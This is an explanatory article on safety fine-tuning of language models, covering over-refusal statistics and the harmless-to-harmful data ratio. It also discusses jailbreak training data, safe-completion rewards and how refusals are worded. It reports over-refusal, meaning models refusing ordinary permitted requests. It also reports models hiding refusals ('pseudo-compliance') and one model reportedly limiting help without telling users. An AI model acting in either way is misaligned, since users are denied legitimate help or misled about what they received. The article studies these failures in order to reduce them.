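Adding more safety data of the same kind had little effect. In the same study, the Llama model trained on 2,400 random examples from one part of TRIDENT had 2.3% unsafe replies and 52.1% over-refusal, compared with 2.0% and 49.2% when trained on all 19,000. The larger set made Qwen3.5-9B somewhat safer but raised its over-refusal from 35.4% to 40.4%.

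Fine-tuning an already safe model for a task such as maths can weaken its refusals, and mixing in safety examples is supposed to prevent this. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of safety examples and found that mixes that reduced harmful replies generally increased refusals on XSTest. A little data from the Aegis safety dataset cut harmful replies sharply, but adding more sometimes raised them again. Adding more data from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, made the models less safe.

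The source of the safety data made a large difference even at a fixed ratio of 100 task examples to one safety example. Averaged over seven tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 20.2% of harmful prompts without safety data, 7.5% with random examples from Aegis and 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. One of the lowest-ranked examples in their paper has a "safe" reply that goes along with a question about slipping an insect into someone's food. A model trained on such replies learns to comply with harmful requests, so a team should read a sample of its safety data before adjusting the ratio.

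### Harmless requests that share the harmful ones' cues

A harmful request usually contains plenty of harmless material. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video involves asking for help and making a video, which are both unobjectionable. Training associates refusal with the whole request, including these harmless cues, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

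To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it to retrieve documents legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed initially refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them, along with 96% of much looser paraphrases.

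The rewrites can also serve as harmless training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard dataset, using the same harmful training requests in both cases.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With general instructions | With matched rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
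| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Training on the matched rewrites gave much better results on harmless requests with about a ninetieth of the data, but made the model modestly less safe. However, the comparison model is suspiciously bad. It refused nearly every school maths problem even though it had just trained on thousands of ordinary answers, and shared triggers can hardly explain that. The training setup probably gave the refusals influence far out of proportion to their number. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can count replies that apologise and then help as refusals.

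With reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the general instructions caused little over-refusal on everyday requests, 6.7% compared with 4.4% for the rewrites. The rewrites still greatly reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench, but the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The drawbacks of matched data therefore depend on the training method.

A contrast pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and propaganda but answer factual political questions. In one pair, the harmless request is for an account of what the Australian Border Force did to implement a refugee policy, and the harmful request is for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. Many people would call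 the second request ordinary political opinion, so it counts as harmful only under the paper's refusal policy.

The researchers took the harmless request from each of 4,986 pairs of harmless and harmful requests, added these to a training set with over 32,000 refusals, and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones, so the model answered about 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. In other runs, changing the random seed moved the refusal rate by up to 6.5 points for harmless requests and 3.1 for harmful ones. The drop for harmless requests is therefore much too large to be chance. The drop for harmful requests is less certain, although a similar one appeared on another model.

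The benefit was mostly limited to the topic of the pairs, so a team can't expect pairs about politics to reduce over-refusal on medical questions. In a later comparison, adding 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs, with checked replies, lowered over-refusal on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen and from 82.0% to 28.7% for a distilled DeepSeek model. XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 18.0% to 19.2%.

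To reduce over-refusal more broadly, López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording. Training on these reduced refusals on XSTest. However, ten of the 18 types of request correspond to XSTest's own ten types, so the gain on other harmless requests may be smaller.

Pairs can also introduce a new surface cue. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could do well on new pairs by answering questions and refusing instructions. Testing the model with a harmless instruction, such as to write a neutral summary of the same policy, would help reveal this.

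### Harmful requests that the model sometimes answers

The harmful half of the data also leaves room for selection, because a request that the model already refuses every time teaches it little. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for requests on which Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B were inconsistent. The requests were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful aim, for example as role play. For each model, the procedure was:

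1. Generate 64 replies to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, and have three guard models vote on whether each reply is harmful.
2. Keep the jailbreaks that produced both harmful and safe replies. This left 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.
3. Train on the half with the highest rate of harmful replies, using one of the model's own safe replies to each as the target. For comparison, train on a random half.
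4. Repeat both runs, alternating each jailbreak with a harmless request in the same elaborate style.

The table shows the share of new jailbreaks that succeeded and the share of harmless requests in jailbreak style that the model refused.

| Training data | 8B: jailbreaks that succeed | 8B: harmless refused | 3B: jailbreaks that succeed | 3B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
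| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on jailbreaks alone taught both models to refuse almost anything that looked like one. The 8B model also refused more plain requests, going from 4.5% before training to 32.0% after training on the hardest half of the jailbreaks. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless requests left that figure at 4.7%, so the increase came from the jailbreak data and not from fine-tuning itself.

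Mixing in harmless requests undid much of this damage, but it doubled the number of examples, so the mixed runs changed both the size and the composition of the training set. Mixing also made the models somewhat less safe. On WildGuardMix, the 8B model trained on the mixed random half gave harmful replies to 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.2% for the original. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' statement that the mixed models' rates of harmful replies stayed well below the original's on all three of their safety tests.

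In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest jailbreaks lowered the jailbreak success rate by about three points on both models but raised refusals of harmless requests by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. The hardest jailbreaks also aren't necessarily the closest to the boundary between refusing and complying. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten is well inside the region where the model complies, farther from the boundary than one that works half the time, which is close to it.

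Zhang and colleagues selected harmful requests on a similar principle. Their method, DataRx, compares the model's internal activity for its own reply and for the recorded safe reply, and picks the examples where the recorded reply is a much stronger refusal. With BeaverTails, Llama 3's rate of harmful replies was 13.7% after training on these examples, compared with 59.2% for random examples. Much of that improvement probably came from keeping bad replies out of the training data, since a simpler method that kept only refusals and sampled evenly across kinds of harm reached 27.9%. With Aegis, the rate was 7.5% for random selection, 6.0% for the simpler method and 4.3% for DataRx. The published tables for these comparisons leave out over-refusal, so the safer models may also have refused more harmless requests.

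### Whether selection does more than the ratio

A fair comparison would keep the number of examples fixed and change either the ratio or the way of choosing examples. The LIS study by Li and colleagues comes closest to this. Each row below gives results for the same Llama model after training on 2,400 examples, with error rates averaged over the study's outside tests.

| Training examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
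|---|---|---|
| Random harmful requests | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| Selected harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half selected harmful, half borderline harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| The same mix, selected by another method | 4.4% | 39.1% |
| Borderline harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The selection method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to pick requests that together covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. Li and colleagues credit this method with most of the dataset's advantage, but when applied to harmful requests alone, it barely changed unsafe replies and slightly increased over-refusal. Replacing half of the harmful requests with borderline ones cut over-refusal by 29 points.

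Selection had more effect within the mixed data. When a language model decided which features counted as safety-related, over-refusal was 11 points higher on Llama and three points higher on Qwen3.5-9B. Both methods chose from the same pool of borderline prompts, so this doesn't compare examples near the boundary with examples far from it. No run replaced the borderline requests with ordinary harmless ones, so it is unclear how much of the 29 points came from the ratio and how much from the kind of harmless request.

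Xue and colleagues tested the effect of closeness to the boundary more directly. They replaced their matched harmless rewrites with looser paraphrases, apparently in equal number, which would keep the ratio of harmful to harmless requests the same. The model refused 21.1% of everyday requests with the matched rewrites, 54.6% with moderately loose paraphrases and 60.3% with the loosest. It also became slightly safer, answering 3.5% and 4.2% of SORRY-Bench requests with the two looser sets, down from 8.0%.

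The other experiments on harmless data only suggest an answer, because the amount of data also varied. López-Ávila and colleagues added their pairs to existing data, and Xue and colleagues' main comparison was between 248 examples and 22,000. Gupta and colleagues kept the size fixed when they compared the hardest jailbreaks with random ones, but they were testing the choice of harmful requests.

The choice of harmless requests therefore seems to matter more for over-refusal than the choice of harmful ones. We still don't know whether it matters more than the ratio of harmless to harmful requests. Comparing four training sets of 2,400 examples each could settle this. Harmless requests would make up a quarter or a half of each set, and they would be either ordinary or closely matched to the harmful ones. If the set with a quarter matched requests led to less over-refusal than the set with half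 ordinary requests, at a similar level of safety, the choice of harmless requests would matter more than the ratio.

### Building and checking a mix

A reasonable starting point is about equal numbers of harmful and borderline harmless requests, with many of the harmless ones derived from the harmful ones. For "How much laxative should I put in my flatmate's milk?", a good harmless counterpart is "My flatmate put laxatives in my milk. What should I do?", which keeps the same details and removes only the plan to hurt someone. Using a similar mix of questions and instructions in both groups keeps sentence form from becoming a cue for harm.

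Ambiguous requests should not be put in the harmless half by default. The instructions for generating LIS told the judging model to accept a request despite some ambiguity or risk, unless it was directly harmful. One of the sample prompts asks for the best age to start refusing basic services to elderly people. A single professional annotator checked 200 finished examples and accepted 91% of them as both harmless and likely to trigger a refusal. A team with a stricter policy would have to sort the ambiguous prompts again.

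Measuring over-refusal also takes more than one test, because models can rank differently on different tests. After training on all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmless requests in jailbreak style, the Llama model refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 48.7% of those in another test, FalseReject. The LIS model refused 34.8% on XSTest and 10.5% on FalseReject. The method for writing LIS prompts was modelled on FalseReject's, which probably helped the LIS model on that test.

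A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B had rates of 40.7% and 11.7%. A sample of 21 models can't rule out a moderate correlation, and Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 32 models in which the safer ones did refuse more. Still, a model can both refuse many harmless requests and comply with many harmful ones, and a team that reports only one rate would miss that.

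The refused requests often show what to change. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 500 harmless requests, and 40 of the 60 mention medicines. The training data probably lacks harmless questions about medicines, and adding a few hundred would be better than changing the overall ratio. The team should then also retest harmful requests about medicines, because the model is most likely to start answering those. If the 60 instead have nothing in common, refusals probably have too much weight, and a larger share of harmless requests is the simpler remedy.

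## Choosing the response to train for an ambiguous request

A choice between refusing and answering works for a request that only looks dangerous, such as the question about killing weeds, but not for one whose purpose the model can't determine. If the team labels such a request "unsafe", the model learns to refuse even people with a good reason to ask, and if the team labels it "safe", the model learns to help even people with a bad one.

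For example, a user might ask, "Which laxatives have no taste in a drink?" The user may have a constipated child who spits out medicine, or may want to spike the milk that a flatmate keeps stealing. The model could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the model writes | If a parent is asking | If the user plans to drug someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | That it can't help | No help | No help |
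| Answer in full | Product names and how to mix them | Full help | Full help |
| Answer the safe part | That a pharmacist can suggest a product for the child, and that giving medicine secretly is dangerous | Some help | A warning and little else |
| Ask | Who is the laxative for, and do they know about it? | Help after one more message | Help if the user lies |

The best choice depends on who is likely to be asking and how much harm the full answer could do. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who send this message are parents or carers. Refusing would deny those 98 an answer in order to hinder two people who could read the packets in any pharmacy, so a full answer is defensible. If the request were for help growing a dangerous virus, withholding the details would be justified even with the same proportions.

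Asking the user to clarify relies on an honest answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A clarifying question is therefore most useful when honest users who make the same request need different responses and a dishonest user couldn't get anything very dangerous by lying.

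### Rewarding a safe and useful reply

OpenAI's method for training partial answers is called safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking how to light the compound. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the request, although the figures were what made an answer dangerous.

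Safe-completion training has two stages:

1. A model receives each request with the relevant safety policy and chooses between a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe replies. The model then trains on the remaining replies and the reasoning behind them, without the policy in the input.
2. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful each reply is (h) and another scores how well it follows the policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is r = h × s.

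A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, the laxative question might work out like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Safe part only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Question to the user | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

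The partial answer scores highest here, but the formula doesn't impose a strict safety limit. If the safety grader scored the full answer 0.8, as a mild violation, that answer would be chosen instead. The method therefore depends heavily on how the grader scores borderline replies.

The reward probably also discourages clarifying questions. Both graders see only the request and the final reply, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible later. Asking the user also isn't one of the three trained responses. A team that wants its model to ask would need to grade the conversation after the user has answered.

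OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

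### What safe-completions improved

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in data, design and general ability.

Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
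|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply judged more helpful than its rival's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The researchers also used a model to grade replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts and to sort the prompts by apparent intent. The prompts with unclear intent, which the paper calls dual-use, are the closest to ambiguous requests. In the controlled pair, safe-completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was nine percentage points safer than o3 on these prompts, but its other advantages may explain part of the difference.

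The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. This is partly a result of the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3. A model that adds a suitable alternative to every refusal would gain two points without getting better at recognising intent. For ambiguous requests, the improvement in safety is the better argument for safe-completions.

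On 620 prompts related to biological risks, by contrast, safety stayed about the same in the controlled pair and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point. The two experiments suggest that partial answers can improve either safety or helpfulness without hurting the other, but not that both will improve on every subject.

### How developers handled ambiguity in 2026

OpenAI has since made safe completion its main measure of how a model handles difficult requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a reply as a safe completion if neither its text nor the model's actions break the policy, so a refusal and a careful partial answer can both pass. OpenAI separately checks for refusals of legitimate requests and for unnecessary or judgemental caveats. Another test uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation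 may.

The right response can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic gives vetted organisations Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards in some areas. For everyone else, separate classifiers block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless or borderline uses, although the model itself rarely refuses sensitive but harmless requests.

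A classifier may refuse a request that the model would have answered. Training the model further on partial answers won't fix this, because the model doesn't determine the response in these cases.

Anthropic also measures failures to refuse and over-refusals separately. On its Transparency Hub, it reports a test with 61 forbidden cybersecurity requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each run ten times (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Newer models don't always improve on both measures. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

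### A reward for safety alone

The Qwen Team tried two rewards on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning or answer directly. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes, the first reward depended only on the guard model's labels:

- 1 if both the reasoning and the reply are "safe"
- 0 otherwise, including when either is "controversial"

This rule gives a response a reward of 0 if it is labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" and 1 otherwise. A refusal almost always gets 1. If a partial answer has a 10% chance of getting one of those labels, its average reward is 0.9. Helping adds no reward, so the model learns to refuse.

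The second, hybrid reward used a helpfulness score H from another model:

- min(−10, H) if the reasoning or reply is unsafe
- min(−5, H) if the reply is a refusal
- H otherwise

The table shows results without written reasoning. Two models, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals.

| Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
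| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The hybrid reward avoided near-universal refusal, but the model's measured safety depends on the judge. On 2,000 harmful prompts, a safety rate of 98.1% would mean 38 unsafe replies, and one of 86.5% would mean 270. The judges nearly agreed about the model that refused almost everything, probably because refusals are easy to classify, but disagreed about the hybrid-reward model.

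The formula may have encouraged some of those unsafe replies. Suppose a helpful reply has a chance q of being unsafe, and an H of 2 if it is safe. Its average reward is 2(1 − q) − 10q, which is higher than the −5 for a refusal whenever q is below 58%. The model can therefore get a higher reward by answering than by refusing, even when the answer is more likely to be unsafe than safe. A larger penalty for unsafe replies, or a smaller one for refusals, would lower that limit.

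All the training prompts were harmful, so neither reward directly trained the model to handle harmless requests. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the report doesn't specify which of these the refusal rate covers. Neither 96.6% nor 5.3% corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 210, so the rate probably includes harmful prompts. If so, the 96.6% rate doesn't measure over-refusal, and many of those refusals were appropriate.

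The hybrid reward also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9 to 51.2 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

This experiment can't show what the middle label contributed, because the second reward added a helpfulness score and penalised refusals, and its formula doesn't specify whether "controversial" still counted as unsafe. Four runs would separate these effects by using each reward twice, once with controversial replies counted as unsafe and once with them counted as safe.

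### How the wording of refusals causes over-refusal

Even when refusing is the right choice, the wording of the refusal in the training example affects how the model treats other requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the 256 refusals.

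The table gives the share of harmless but alarming requests that each model properly answered. The requests came from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest.

| Base model | Statement, then reasons | Reasons, then statement | Reasons only | Reasons that name the requested act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 56% | 65% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 60% | 76% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 55% | 68% | 73% |
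| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 63% | 71% | 76% |

Removing the statement improved every model's result by 20 to 25 percentage points. Training on the statement alone gave 42% to 55%, so the reasons didn't cause the over-refusal. Length didn't cause it either, because when Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the statement, models trained on them still answered far more harmless requests than models trained on the statement alone.

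The models became only slightly less safe. They complied with at most 3% of the requests in either of two harmful test sets after training on the statement and reasons, 6% after training on reasons only, and 8% when the reasons named the requested act.

Repetition seems to matter more than the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety example, Llama's score fell from 65% to 45%, close to the 40% it had with a refusal statement. With 15 different refusal statements, it scored 55%. Both results fit the earlier concern that a model trained on repetitive refusals learns to apologise whenever a request looks alarming.

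Even the best version failed to answer 16% of these harmless requests, and the training data contained no harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. Varying the wording of refusals therefore complements a better mix of requests but can't replace it. The tests also don't cover ambiguous requests.

A more sympathetic template can cause similar problems. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 supportive refusals for subjects such as self-harm and violence and matched them to 8,019 prompts, an average of about 570 prompts per refusal. A Qwen model fine-tuned on these examples refused and recommended outside help almost every time, but its replies became less relevant, and the behaviour generalised poorly to other subjects.

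Giving the original model detailed instructions worked better, raising its average quality score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Some increase was expected because the instructions asked for the features that the judge scored, such as referrals to outside help. But the model could also adapt its reply to the user, which a model doesn't learn from 14 fixed replies. A team could use such instructions to generate varied replies, check them and train on them instead.

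### When a partial answer leaks harm or hides a refusal

The main safety objection to partial answers is that they still give a malicious user some help. A user can also ask for the missing pieces one at a time, until several acceptable replies add up to a harmful one. Long replies make this more likely. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tended to write longer and more detailed replies than it should. Yuan and colleagues' controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit acts.

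Refusal training has the same weakness when a user hides their purpose, as o3's full answer about the fireworks compound shows. When safe-completion models fail, their failures also seem milder. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so its lower percentage isn't just the result of adding mild failures. In the controlled pair, human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer replies from the safe-completion model.

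These results support training the model to give partial answers on subjects where general information does little harm by itself. They don't apply to subjects where even a fragment of information is dangerous, and for those the team should train the model to refuse.

A partial answer can also hide the fact that the model is withholding something. Kim and Kim use the term "pseudo-compliance" for one version of this, in which the model appears to answer but avoids the request or buries its answer in warnings. Automatic checks often miss it. WildGuard classified 68% of one model's replies to OKTest as compliant, while human raters classified 58% as compliant. The Qwen Team used WildGuard to count refusals, so the hybrid model's reported refusal rate of 5.3% may be too low.

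Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 by deliberately limiting its help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to this measure in the June system card. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, records that Anthropic soon reversed the decision. Flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, and developers would receive a reason. Hidden limits harm honest users in the same way whether they are deliberate or a side effect of training, because users may rely on an answer without knowing that it is incomplete.

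The simplest remedy is to train the model to state what it is leaving out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and alternatives. For the laxative question, the model could explain the danger of medicating someone secretly, suggest asking a pharmacist, and finish by saying that it hasn't named any products.

This conflicts somewhat with Kim and Kim's results, since their models over-refused least with no refusal statement. The models scored 8 to 16 points lower with the statement last than without it, and lower still with it first. Honesty with the user seems worth that loss, and varied wording and matched harmless requests may recover some of it.

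### What to log

A single "refused" or "answered" field would not record most of these failures. For each reply, a team should log the request, earlier conversation, policy version, any account restriction, and whether the model or a separate classifier chose the response. Raters can then add the fields below for a sample of replies.

| Failure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The request's label and the type of response | Refusals of requests that raters call harmless |
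| Leak in one reply | The reply's safety and the severity of any harm | Partial answers that contain usable harmful detail |
| Leak across replies | The safety of the whole conversation | An unsafe total made of replies that each passed |
| Hidden refusal | Whether the user got what they asked for, and whether the model admitted withholding anything | "No" to both |
| Useless question | The user's answer and the model's next reply | The same reply whatever the user answers |
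| Learned template | The first few words of each reply | One opening on many unrelated requests |

Suppose a team samples 500 replies that its classifier counts as answers. Raters find that 60 don't give the user what they asked for, and that only 20 of those include an acknowledgment of this. The other 40, or 8% of the sample, are hidden refusals that the classifier's refusal rate omits. If 30 of the 40 open with the same sentence, the team should first look for that sentence in its training data.
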